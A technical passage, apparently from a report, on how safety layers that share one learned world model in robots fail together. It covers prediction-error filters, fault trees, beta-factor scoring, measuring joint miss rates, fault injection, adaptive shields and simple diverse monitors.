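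The method comes with a coverage guarantee, which bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for one of their simulations, there is at least a 95 percent chance that this happens on no more than a share

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

of the T steps in a run. The 0.2 is the target rate of the adaptive method, the 0.1 comes from the upper limit on the radius, and the last term allows for the time the method needs to adapt. For a run of 100 steps, the bound is 47 percent, and for very long runs it approaches 30 percent.

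This guarantee is weak and covers prediction errors, not accidents. Like the maze filters' average miss rates, it allows the exceptions to cluster at the most dangerous moments. Cao and Bansal add that the guarantee assumes new runs resemble the recorded ones. The filter's interventions can violate this assumption, because the recordings may not contain any recoveries.

### Tests with deliberately wrong models

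In Cao and Bansal's slippery-zone simulation, UNISafe's disagreement and ACoFi's score both stayed too low to prevent a crash. Maps of the ensemble's disagreement showed no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside of the zone. A likely reason is that the ensemble's inputs, a latent and an action, resembled the training data even though the action now had a different result. The observed prediction error did rise sharply when the car entered the zone, because each new image showed the car farther along than the model had predicted. The uncertainty set widened, the lowest safety value in it fell, and the backup policy steered the car away from the obstacle.

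The next test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Cao and Bansal first ran it with only the world model's natural errors. Their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. They then made the model wrong on purpose in two ways. In some runs, they changed the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05. In others, they fed the model camera images that were two or four steps old.

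With these faults, UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but the robot often stalled. The ensemble repeatedly classified the situation as out of distribution, so the backup policy kept taking over. Cao and Bansal suspect that the ensemble disagrees more readily here because the task is much more complex than driving the simulated car. Their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi, but it left more runs unfinished than before, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

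Finally, they tested a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed motions under each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. When the motions resembled the training data, every filter prevented a significant number of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, ACoFi and the original latent safety filter prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the camera images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

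| Fault | Ensemble disagreement (UNISafe) | Revised safety value (ACoFi) | Observed prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery zone, simulated car | No alarm; the car crashed | No reaction for several steps; the car crashed | Rose on entering the zone; the car avoided the obstacle |
| Wrong time step or old images, simulated arm | Fewest failures, but frequent stalls | More failures than with prediction error | Highest success rate |
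| Forceful throw, real arm | Many failures prevented | Few failures prevented | Many failures prevented |
| Old images, real arm | At most half as many failures prevented as with prediction error | At most half as many failures prevented as with prediction error | Most failures prevented |

The ensemble's results make sense if it detects unfamiliar inputs rather than wrong predictions. The forceful throw was an unusual action, and the ensemble takes the action as an input. Old camera images, however, each look normal. Cao and Bansal think these images led the model to predictions that were wrong but still familiar. In one run with old images, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold even though the model's error was high.

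Observed prediction error did well in all these tests, but the faults suited it because a faster car, a wrong time step and an old image all produce a mismatch that shows up while the robot does its task. The throwing test also used replays, in which the task policy could not react to an intervention, so that test could not show the kind of stalling that UNISafe caused in the simulation. The new filter takes about 40 milliseconds of computing per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others, although that was fast enough for an arm that acts 15 times a second.

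### Errors that do not show up in time

Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive. This seems likely to matter most when the model is wrong about an action the robot has not yet taken, because a prediction error appears only after the robot acts. In the wet-road example, the error appears only when the car brakes. Until then, the recorded errors are small, and the radius may even shrink as the car approaches the obstacle. The slippery zone was easier because the higher speed affected every step, whatever the car was doing.

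The uncertainty set provides some protection before a large error appears, since its radius is rarely zero. But its size reflects past errors, which may be poor predictors of the next one. A robot could test its brakes while it still has room to stop, but Cao and Bansal's filter does not choose actions to gain information.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, prepare for bad outcomes in advance. In their example, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may land the egg properly or flip it over, depending on things the robot cannot observe, such as the amount of oil on the spatula. Seo and Bajcsy train a network to choose the worst plausible next latent at every imagined step, and they train the safety value and backup policy against those choices. A latent counts as plausible only if it fits the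 dynamics model's predicted distribution and resembles the training data. They calibrate both limits on held-out recordings before the robot starts work.

This method reduced the failure rate from 11.4 to 3.8 percent in a simulation where a car's steering randomly reversed direction, and from 44 to 13 percent on a real robot arm. It can protect a robot before it makes any observable error. However, the calibration relies on new runs resembling the held-out recordings. The set of plausible outcomes should include a slipping egg if some of those recordings involve an oily spatula. Otherwise, even the worst outcome in the set may be too optimistic.

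Prediction error may not reveal a different problem, in which the encoder discards important information. Cao and Bansal's filter compares a predicted latent with one from the same world model's encoder. On one of Mootz and colleagues' contaminated fibers, the two can match exactly while the robot is in a dangerous state. Enlarging the uncertainty set may make the robot more cautious, but the prediction error would not cause the filter to enlarge it.

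An encoder can also replace something unfamiliar with something from its training data. Hansen and Wang describe a world model that receives an image of a new maze and reconstructs it with the agent and goal in the right places but the walls of a training maze. Later predictions start from the wrong walls. If the encoder makes the same substitution at every step, the predicted and inferred latents will match even though both encode the wrong walls. Comparing the reconstructed image with the camera image could expose the mistake even if comparing latents does not.

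In Cao and Bansal's design, the encoder receives the predicted latent as well as the new observation. If the encoder relies heavily on the prediction, it will pull the inferred latent toward the predicted one, making the measured error smaller than the real error. In their tests, the measured error was still large enough to be useful, but the encoder might rely on the prediction more when images are poor or ambiguous.

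### When the estimate counts as a separate layer

An uncertainty estimate works as a separate layer only if the model's error changes something the estimate measures, early enough for the backup policy to save the robot. An ensemble can meet this condition for an unfamiliar object or an unusual action, even though it shares its encoder and training data with the other layers. For a floor that looks familiar but has become slippery, observed prediction error is more promising, because the next observation contains information the model lacked when it made its prediction.

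A warning is also of little use if the response to it depends on the same mistake. Cao and Bansal's filter searches for a low safety value, but that value comes from a critic trained inside the world model. If the critic rates every latent in the widened uncertainty set as safe, the filter still won't intervene. The backup policy comes from the same training and can share the error. In the slippery zone, the critic and backup policy were good enough to save the car, but a larger change in the physics could make them fail even if the alarm were immediate.

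An overall detection rate can hide these differences. Suppose the shared model makes an optimistic error on 10,000 of every million dangerous actions, and the shield and the barrier function accept all 10,000. Unfamiliar objects cause 7,000 of these errors, and the ensemble stops 90 percent of those. The other 3,000 occur when a familiar-looking floor has become slippery, and the ensemble stops none of them. Overall, it stops 63 percent of the errors and lets 3,700 dangerous actions through. If wet weather causes slippery floors to account for 7,000 errors and unfamiliar objects for only 3,000, the ensemble stops 27 percent and lets 7,300 through. A second ensemble trained on the same latents would probably miss the same 7,000 slippery-floor errors. A monitor of prediction error that caught 80 percent of them in time would stop 5,600.

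## How can shared failures be found and measured in a given system?

The joint miss rates in most of the examples so far come from assumed numbers. An engineer with a real robot has to find out which ingredients its safety layers share and how often the layers miss the same danger. From the design alone, the engineer can draw up a dependency table and a fault tree, which show where shared failures can occur. A scoring method gives a rough figure for common causes that nobody has listed. Measuring the joint miss rate itself requires a test in which all the layers judge the same dangerous actions.

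### A table of dependencies

Suppose the delivery robot has a camera, an encoder, an ensemble of five dynamics networks, a shield, a barrier function, a disagreement monitor and a braking policy. The shield and the barrier function use the ensemble's average prediction, while the monitor uses the spread of its predictions. The engineer makes a table with a row for each ingredient and a column for each layer.

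| Ingredient | Shield | Barrier function | Disagreement monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamics ensemble | Average prediction | Average prediction | Spread of predictions |
| Training recordings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failure labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Braking policy | Simulates it and runs it | Assumes its stopping distance | Runs it |
| Optimization solver | No | Yes | No |
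| Alarm threshold | No | No | Yes |

A row with an entry in every column marks an ingredient that could cause every layer to fail. It helps to note how each layer uses the ingredient, because some faults may not affect every layer. For example, all three layers fail if all five networks predict too short a braking distance, but the monitor can still react if only the average is too short and the networks disagree. The engineer should therefore split the ensemble's row into errors that the networks share and errors on which they disagree.

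Some things that safety layers share don't appear on a diagram of the robot. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) repeats a list of typical shared factors from nuclear engineering, including installation, maintenance, procedures and location. For the robot, the list might also include the onboard computer and the person who set all the thresholds. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, adds clocks and the authority to act. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) argues that redundancy has to be independent of the safety world model where the safety check itself is at risk.

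The table doesn't show whether an ingredient is faulty. An engineer can check the encoder for one danger at a time, using scene pairs like those from the maze experiment. Mootz and colleagues found 1,794 candidate pairs by simulating many ball positions, speeds and actions with the block in two different places, then drew 600 at random. The two latents of a typical pair were 0.88 times as far apart as the latents of unrelated scenes with the separate safety encoder, and 0.011 times as far apart with the jointly trained one. An engineer could build similar pairs for wet floors or glass doors, but not for a danger that nobody has thought of.

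### A fault tree

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 to analyze the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree starts from an event to avoid, called the top event, and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

For the delivery robot, the top event is a fall down the stairs after the policy proposes a dangerous action. The action goes ahead only if all three layers miss the danger, so an AND gate joins the three misses. Each miss has several possible causes under an OR gate:

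- The shield misses if the encoder discards the danger (E), if all the networks share an optimistic error (D), if the average prediction is optimistic but the networks disagree (A), or if the shield has a fault of its own (S).
- The barrier function misses because of E, D, A or a fault of its own (B).
- The monitor misses because of E, D or a fault of its own, such as a loose threshold (M).

The robot also falls if a layer refuses the action but the braking policy fails (P). The whole tree is then

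fall = [(E or D or A or S) and (E or D or A or B) and (E or D or M)] or P

which simplifies to

fall = E or D or P or (A and M) or (S and B and M)

Each term on the last line is a minimal cut set, a set of faults that together cause the top event but would not if any one were missing. A fault in the shared encoder and the shared dynamics error are each cut sets of size one. The layers' own faults cause a fall only if three of them coincide. The table adds invented probabilities, assuming that separate faults are independent.

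| Minimal cut set | Probability | Falls per million dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder discards the danger | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All networks share an optimistic error | 2 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Braking policy fails | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| Average is optimistic, and the monitor has a fault | 5 in 1,000 × 1 in 100 | 50 |
| Shield, barrier function and monitor each have a fault | 1 in 100, three times | 1 |

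There are about 3,550 falls in total. Making the faults of all three layers ten times rarer would prevent fewer than 50 of them, while halving the shared dynamics error would prevent 1,000.

A single cut set can also dominate the fault tree of a real system. Bao and colleagues analyzed a digital system that shuts down a nuclear reactor through four redundant divisions. Its fault tree had 13 minimal cut sets, but one, a common-cause mechanical failure of the control rods, accounted for more than 95 percent of the failure probability.

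A fault tree needs a different definition of failure for a learned component. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) adds a learned sign detector to the fault tree of an emergency braking system and defines the detector's basic event as insufficient performance rather than a random hardware failure. The probability of insufficient performance depends on the situations the system encounters. Rain, for example, may make an encoder error more likely without making it certain, and this kind of dependence is awkward to represent with a fault tree's logic gates. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) argues that a tree structure drastically limits what engineers can model, and uses a network of causes with conditional probabilities instead.

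Software can find the cut sets of a large system. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool that takes a model of the working system, adds faults from a library, and generates the fault tree. The user can also define common causes that trigger several faults, at once or in sequence, such as debris from a burst engine hitting several parts of an aircraft. The tool treats all other faults as independent. It could work out the effects of the encoder discarding information about wet floors, but only if someone first entered that as a possible fault.

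### Scoring the remaining common causes

For causes missing from the tree, engineers often fall back on an estimated beta factor. R. A. Humphreys developed a way to estimate it without failure records, which Bao and colleagues apply to nuclear digital controls. An analyst grades eight sub-factors from A (worst) to E (best): redundancy and diversity, separation, understanding, analysis, the interface between people and machines, safety culture, control, and tests. Each grade earns points based on how important reliability engineers judged the sub-factor to be. Beta is the total divided by 51,000, so it ranges from 0.001 for eight E grades (51 points) to 0.3 for eight A grades (15,300 points).

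Bao and colleagues graded the hardware of eight identical processors that can trigger a reactor shutdown. The hardware scored 2,317 points, which gives a beta of 0.045. A single A grade for understanding contributed 1,800 of those points.

They did not use the same table for the processors' software, because Humphreys had designed it mainly for hardware and all eight processors ran the same program. As a preliminary solution, they widened the range of possible betas to between 0.001 and 0.999 and put more weight on software diversity and human interaction. This gave the software a beta of 0.429 for a failure of all eight processors, plus 0.568 for a failure of the two processors in the same division. Only about 0.3 percent of a processor's software failures were left as independent.

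Neither table suits learned models. Humphreys chose his limits to match betas reported in the literature of his time, and no comparable failure records exist for safety layers that share a world model. His scale also stops too low. If each layer misses 1 in 100 dangerous actions, the worst possible hardware score corresponds to about 3,000 in a million getting past the stack. A shared error that all the layers accept nine times out of ten could let through 9,000.

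The sub-factors also describe how people designed and built a system, so two teams with equally good training and testing procedures would get the same grades even if only one team's recordings included wet floors. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that technical measures can often deal with common causes of hardware and software faults, whereas when a system doesn't perform well enough, engineers can often minimize the shared factors but not eliminate them. Humphreys' list is still useful as a set of questions for a design review, as long as nobody uses the resulting number in a safety calculation.

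### Counting joint misses

To measure how much the layers' failures overlap, the engineer has every layer judge the same dangerous actions and records every decision, even from layers that would normally run only after another layer had accepted the action. Suppose the test covers 1,000 dangerous actions and each of two layers misses 100.

| | Layer 2 misses | Layer 2 catches |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 misses | 60 | 40 |
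| Layer 1 catches | 40 | 860 |

If the layers were independent, they would be expected to miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 actions together. They actually miss 60, far more than chance could explain. The phi correlation expresses the overlap on a scale where 0 means independence and, for layers with equal miss rates, 1 means that they miss exactly the same actions:

phi = (0.06 − 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.05 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.56

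The joint miss rate also gives an equivalent number of independent layers. One layer that misses 1 action in 10 lets through 10 percent, and two independent ones let through 1 percent. The pair lets through 6 percent, which corresponds to

ln 0.06 ÷ ln 0.1 ≈ 1.2 layers

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) finds that using two language models to check an AI agent's actions is equivalent to having about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while using one such model plus a set of fixed rules is equivalent to having about 1.9 to 2.1.

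Both figures need care when the miss rates differ. If one layer misses 10 percent of dangerous actions and the other misses 1 percent, phi cannot exceed about 0.3, even if the worse layer misses everything the better one misses. The formula for the equivalent number of layers then uses the geometric mean of the miss rates in place of 0.1. The count of joint misses should therefore always accompany these figures.

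The labels for dangerous actions must come from outside the world model. If the engineer used the model to select dangerous actions, the test would leave out every action that the model wrongly classifies as safe, and those are the actions the safety layers are most likely to miss together. A simulator can provide the labels, but Wang and colleagues warn that it may share omissions with the system under test. If neither the simulator nor the training data include wet floors, the test will not reveal failures on wet floors.

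Pairwise tests do not show how often all three layers miss together, as *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) also notes. If a third layer also misses 100 of the 1,000 actions, and each pair misses 60 together, all three could miss between 20 and 60 together. The stack would then be equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.7 independent layers.

No published study appears to have measured how often a shield, a barrier function and an uncertainty estimate built on one learned model miss the same dangers. Mootz and colleagues compared their filters one at a time, as did Cao and Bansal. Wang and colleagues cite no joint validation of a safety filter and a prediction-error monitor. They say such a validation would have to test the sensors the two share, their response deadlines, and whether a feasible action remains.

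The closest measurement is of two failure monitors for robot arms. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that encodes the current camera images and scores the risk of failure. They then trained a predictor that uses the detector's encoding and the proposed actions to predict the next encoding, which the same scoring network evaluates. They tested the monitors on runs by two general-purpose robot policies, OpenVLA and π0.

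| Policy | Failed runs | Detector missed | Predictor missed | Both missed | Both, if independent | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75 | 30 | 17 | 13 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| π0 | 60 | 13 | 18 | 9 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

The monitors missed the same failures about twice as often as independent ones would have, with phi values of about 0.40 and 0.45. Adding the second monitor to the detector still reduced the number of missed OpenVLA failures from 30 to 13. But the samples are small and consist of failed tasks, not dangerous actions. Some of the failures may also have been hard for any monitor to recognize, so the overlap can't all be attributed to the shared encoder and scoring network.

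The order in which layers act can also hide an overlap. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied three monitors in sequence to a vision system for landing aircraft and measured what each one added. A monitor tied to the supervised model did well in an earlier experiment, but in another test it added almost nothing beyond the monitor for out-of-distribution images. The earlier score alone would have led an engineer to overrate the monitor's value to the stack.

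### Separating difficulty from a shared fault

Two layers may miss the same actions because they share a faulty ingredient or because those actions are difficult for almost any layer. To see how many of the joint misses are due to difficulty, the engineer groups the test actions by difficulty and compares observed and predicted joint misses within each group.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 dangerous actions took place in poor light, and each layer missed 70 of these and 30 of the other 900. If the layers failed independently within each group, we would expect 49 joint misses in poor light (70 × 70 ÷ 100) and 1 elsewhere (30 × 30 ÷ 900), or 50 in total. The test found 60, which is 50 more than the original prediction of 10. Lighting accounts for 40 of those 50, and the other 10 remain unexplained.

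Reporting results separately for each group also shows where a layer is worth having. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI models that write and check software, recommends reporting dependence for each class of fault, with confidence intervals. A checker might be independent of the program's author on memory errors but share the author's mistakes about access rights. For the robot, the classes might be unfamiliar objects, slippery floors and dangers the camera cannot see.

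However, grouping joint misses does not by itself establish their cause. They may cluster in poor light because it is difficult for any camera, or only because the shared world model was trained on few dark corridors. Better recordings would help with the gap in training but not with a camera that captures too little light.

In a simulator, the engineer can investigate the cause of joint misses by replacing one component at a time. If the shield catches most of them when given the true state instead of the latent, the encoder or the camera probably caused them. If the true state doesn't help but replacing the dynamics model with the simulator's own dynamics does, the dynamics model caused them.

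### Injecting faults

Joint misses may be too rare to study in ordinary tests, so an engineer can deliberately introduce errors into the shared model and measure how often all the layers then accept a dangerous action. Suppose the engineer makes the model overestimate the braking rate in 200 dangerous situations. The shield accepts the action in 196 of them, the barrier function in 190 and the monitor in 120, and all three accept it in 115. If real errors of this kind affect 1 dangerous action in 500, they cause all three layers to accept about 115/200 × 1/500 of dangerous actions, or 1,150 in a million.

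How the engineer injects the fault affects the result. Adding separate random noise to each network in the ensemble makes the networks disagree, so the monitor will probably raise an alarm and look better than it is. To imitate a gap in the training data, the engineer has to push all the networks' predictions in the same direction.

Changing the dynamics model after training can also be misleading, because a safety value and a braking policy learned from the original model would not contain the new error. A real error, present during training, would have affected both. It is often more realistic to leave the robot's software alone and change the simulated world, as Cao and Bansal did with their slippery zone. Every part trained on the old physics is then wrong in a consistent way.

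### The limits of testing

Suppose the stack faces n dangerous actions and the layers never all miss together. If the true joint miss rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires about 30,000 dangerous actions without a joint miss. At one test a minute, that would take 500 hours.

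Smaller test sets can still rule out the highest rates of joint misses. About 300 tests without a joint miss show that the rate is below 1 in 100. After 1,000 such tests, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so even that result is almost no evidence about whether the layers are independent.

Fault injection can reduce the amount of testing but requires an extra assumption. Suppose an engineer runs 300 dangerous actions and the model makes no optimistic errors. The engineer then injects 300 such errors, and at least one layer refuses the action every time. Each result gives 95 percent confidence in an upper bound of about 1 in 100, the first on the probability of an optimistic error and the second on the probability that every layer misses an injected one. Multiplying the two bounds gives a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the rate of joint misses caused by optimistic errors, with at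 least 90 percent confidence, after 600 tests. This limit holds even if the layers are not independent, but only if the injected errors are at least as hard to catch as the real ones. It also excludes joint misses with other causes.

These results apply only to one version of the robot and one mix of situations. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring dependence again after every model change. For a reinforcement learning agent, that should include each time the policy is retrained, since retraining can change which dangerous actions reach the layers.

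## What makes the layers more independent, and what does it cost?

Once an engineer knows which shared element makes the layers fail together, the obvious remedy is to replace it in at least one layer. Each replacement removes some shared causes of failure but leaves others.

| Change to one layer | Shared cause it removes | Shared cause it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Second dynamics model, new random start | Chance errors of one training run | Gaps in the recordings; the encoder |
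| Second dynamics model, other recordings | Gaps that only the first recordings have | Gaps in both sets; the encoder |
| Different sensor | Dangers the camera cannot capture | Wrong predictions of how the robot will move |
| Fixed worst-case model | Learned errors, up to the assumed worst case | Conditions beyond the worst case; wrong distance readings |
| Shield that adapts to unknown quantities | Errors in the quantities it allows to vary | Changes that its designers ruled out |
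| Simple monitor with a correctness proof | Faults in complex software | Wrong assumptions about what to monitor |

### A second dynamics model

The change that takes the fewest resources is to train a second copy of the dynamics model from a different random start and let one layer use it. The layers then no longer share errors that arose by chance in the first training run. Those errors may have a disproportionate effect because planning can favor a model's optimistic errors, as Wang and colleagues also note. A second model that the planner never uses will often not share them.

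Gaps in the recordings limit how much a second model helps. Suppose the first model makes optimistic errors on 10,000 of every million dangerous actions, 3,000 by chance and 7,000 because the recordings include no wet roads. The second model makes as many chance errors, but independently, so it repeats only about 9 of the first model's 3,000. It probably repeats nearly all of the other 7,000, and so would a third model.

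A different architecture may extrapolate differently. For example, a physics formula that takes friction as an input could predict a longer stopping distance on a slippery road, but someone still has to supply the friction value. Different recordings address the gap directly if they cover conditions that the first set lacks. If both models use the same latents, they also both lack whatever information the encoder discards, which is why Mootz and colleagues tested a separate safety encoder.

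In the TIGARS technical notes (*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, 2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues recommend considering different training data, model architectures and development tools, with a testing team separate from the developers. They also advise against assuming that failures are independent.

An experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues shows how a correlation can change unnoticed. They trained a network to tell attacks from harmless traffic on a computer network, then retrained it with twice as much data. On 170,603 test cases, its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 percent, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. They call these regression faults. In a vehicle, the camera network might catch obstacles that another sensor misses. If retraining makes the network miss those obstacles, the two will fail together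 on them even though the network's average score has improved. The project did not test for this on a vehicle.

Dividing the work between models can also create a new component that they all depend on. On a small radio-controlled car, the project used one network to decide whether the track ahead was straight or curved, then passed the steering to a specialist network for that case. This worked significantly better than a single network in early offline tests. But when the first network confused the two cases, the steering went to the wrong specialist.

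### A different sensor

The project's larger vehicle, a modified golf cart, measured distance with both a stereo camera and LiDAR, a laser sensor. It relied mainly on the LiDAR and used the camera's distance as a check. A safety layer that uses the LiDAR reading directly can detect an obstacle that a camera misses or an encoder discards.

The cart's LiDAR was also supposed to cover the camera's blind spot. In laboratory tests, it sometimes failed to detect an obstacle there or measured its distance inaccurately, a problem that had not appeared in a fully virtual simulation. An engineer who adds a sensor to cover another sensor's weakness therefore has to test it physically in the cases where the other sensor is weak.

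Layers can also share the software that processes a sensor's readings. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, that resulted from a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in the data on the aircraft's angle to the airflow. That software had no diverse backup.

LiDAR alone would not have prevented the wet-road crash, because the layers already had the right distance to the obstacle and were wrong only about the braking. A direct distance check helps in this case only if the required distance comes from somewhere other than the learned model.

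### A fixed worst-case model

An engineer can supply that distance by assuming a low braking rate, such as 2.5 m/s², whatever the world model predicts. At 12 m/s, the car then needs

12² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 28.8 m

With the obstacle 15 m away, this layer would have blocked the action that the three learned layers approved. It would already have intervened at about 28.8 m. The true braking rate was 3 m/s², so the car would have stopped after 24 m, with 4.8 m to spare. The layer doesn't have to detect that the road is wet, and anyone reviewing the design can question the assumed braking rate of 2.5 m/s².

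The drawback is excessive caution on a dry road, where the car can stop in 12 m but the layer keeps 2.4 times that distance. When an obstacle is 15 m away, the layer limits the car to 8.7 m/s, although the brakes could stop it in time from 13.4 m/s on a dry road.

Designers also have to limit which conditions the worst case covers. If ice reduces the braking rate to 1 m/s², a car that starts braking at 28.8 m still hits the obstacle at about 9.3 m/s. To cover ice, the layer would have to require 72 m of clearance at all times, which would make the car useless in a city. The method also works only for dangers with simple physics. A pessimistic stopping distance is easy to calculate, but the worst thing an open bag of candy might do is much harder to specify.

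### Shields that adapt

A shield could start by assuming the worst case and relax that assumption as it gathers data about the road. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without a new proof for each new measurement. An expert writes a model that contains unknown quantities and proves the shield safe for every value of those quantities within adjustable bounds.

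In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and the train's computer knows neither θ nor φ. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least

(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

The shield uses this guaranteed rate to calculate the stopping distance. While the train is running, it works as follows:

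1. Sensors measure the actual acceleration, with some noise.
2. An inference module combines measurements into tighter bounds. Each new bound has a small probability of being wrong, which the module subtracts from a fixed safety budget.
3. The shield checks the proposed action against the current bounds.
4. If the action fails the check, the shield substitutes a fallback, such as full braking.

The agent can learn when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must choose without seeing the measured values. Otherwise it could pick the measurements that happen to permit the most aggressive driving, and the calculated probabilities would no longer be valid. When the budget runs out, the shield keeps its last bounds.

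Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks, with three training runs for each setting. They compared it with an agent that had no shield and with one whose shield never updated its bounds. Neither shielded agent crashed.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train crossing a hill repeatedly | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
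| Train on varied tracks (two settings) | 9.5 and 10.0 | 9.1 and 9.1 | 5.8 and 5.8 | 94 and 103 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

The adaptive shield recovered much of the performance lost with the fixed one. In the bridge task, the robot had to find a bridge at an unknown position. It learned to approach the river, switch on a lamp and move along the bank until it saw the bridge. Similarly, a car might learn to test its brakes early.

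The guarantee holds only in what Feng and colleagues call a compatible environment, one that meets every assumption in the expert's model. Suppose the model allows any braking rate between 2.5 and 7 m/s² but assumes that the rate stays constant during a trip. After several stops on a dry road, the shield might rule out rates below 5.5 m/s² and require only 13.1 m at 12 m/s. If the car then reaches a wet stretch, the shield will let it continue at 15 m, just as the learned layers did. The fixed worst-case layer would still require 28.8 m.

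A better model would let the braking rate vary along the road. Feng and colleagues do this for the slope of a railway track, assuming a limit on how much the slope's effect can change per meter. Their shield relies less on a measurement as the train moves away from where it was taken. Such a limit is reasonable for a railway, but on a road the braking rate could change faster than that at the edge of a puddle.

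In contrast, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, learn the family of possible dynamics from data. Before the agent starts training, they train a set of networks on 1,000 recorded episodes with different gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. The networks serve as building blocks g₁, g₂ and so on, and the predicted next state is a weighted sum:

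next state = b₁g₁(state, action) + b₂g₂(state, action) + …

As the robot moves, a least-squares calculation finds the weights that best fit its recent experience. A robot on a slippery floor therefore gets different weights from one on a rough floor, without any retraining.

When the robot is close to a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the result of each. It lowers the predicted safety of each result by a margin based on recent prediction errors, then picks at random from the highest-scoring actions that remain safe. The margin tends to grow after large errors, like the radius in Cao and Bansal's filter.

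Kwon and colleagues trained simulated robots with values between 0.3 and 1.7 for the hidden quantities. They tested them with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid unsafe actions, had few violations and high rewards. Competing methods generally did worse on one or the other, even though they received the true hidden values. These results suggest that a learned family can extend somewhat beyond its training range. But the tests changed only quantities that had also varied during training, so they provide little evidence about how the method would handle a new kind of change, such as a broken wheel.

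The design also gives the policy the same weights as the shield. If the weights are wrong, the policy may propose an unsuitable action and the shield may approve it for the same reason. Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" when the recordings cover extreme dynamics poorly, and recommend using their shield as one of several layers.

### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby take a different approach to independence, which grew out of the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power plant in the UK. The system has two channels that can each shut down the reactor. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably hope that its design is perfect, meaning no demand would ever make it fail.

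Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system fails on a demand only if both fail. If B is perfect, this cannot happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the most pessimistic assumption possible, that B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

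The multiplication is valid because the second factor is the probability that B contains a fault, not the rate at which B fails. Two fallible channels tend to fail on the same difficult demands, but whether B contains a fault does not depend on which demand arrives. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns. One holds every possible demand, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other holds every program that B's developers might have written, with black balls for the flawed ones. If the proportions of black balls are known, draws from the two urns are independent. The bound already covers any tendency of a flawed B to fail alongside A, because it assumes that a flawed B fails whenever A does.

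For the robot, A could be the whole stack of learned layers and B a small monitor that shares nothing with it. If the stack lets through 9,000 of every million dangerous actions and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is 90 per million. This is an average over the monitors the developers might have produced. For any finished robot, the number is 0 if the monitor is perfect and could be as high as 9,000 per million if it isn't.

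### Uncertainty about the two numbers

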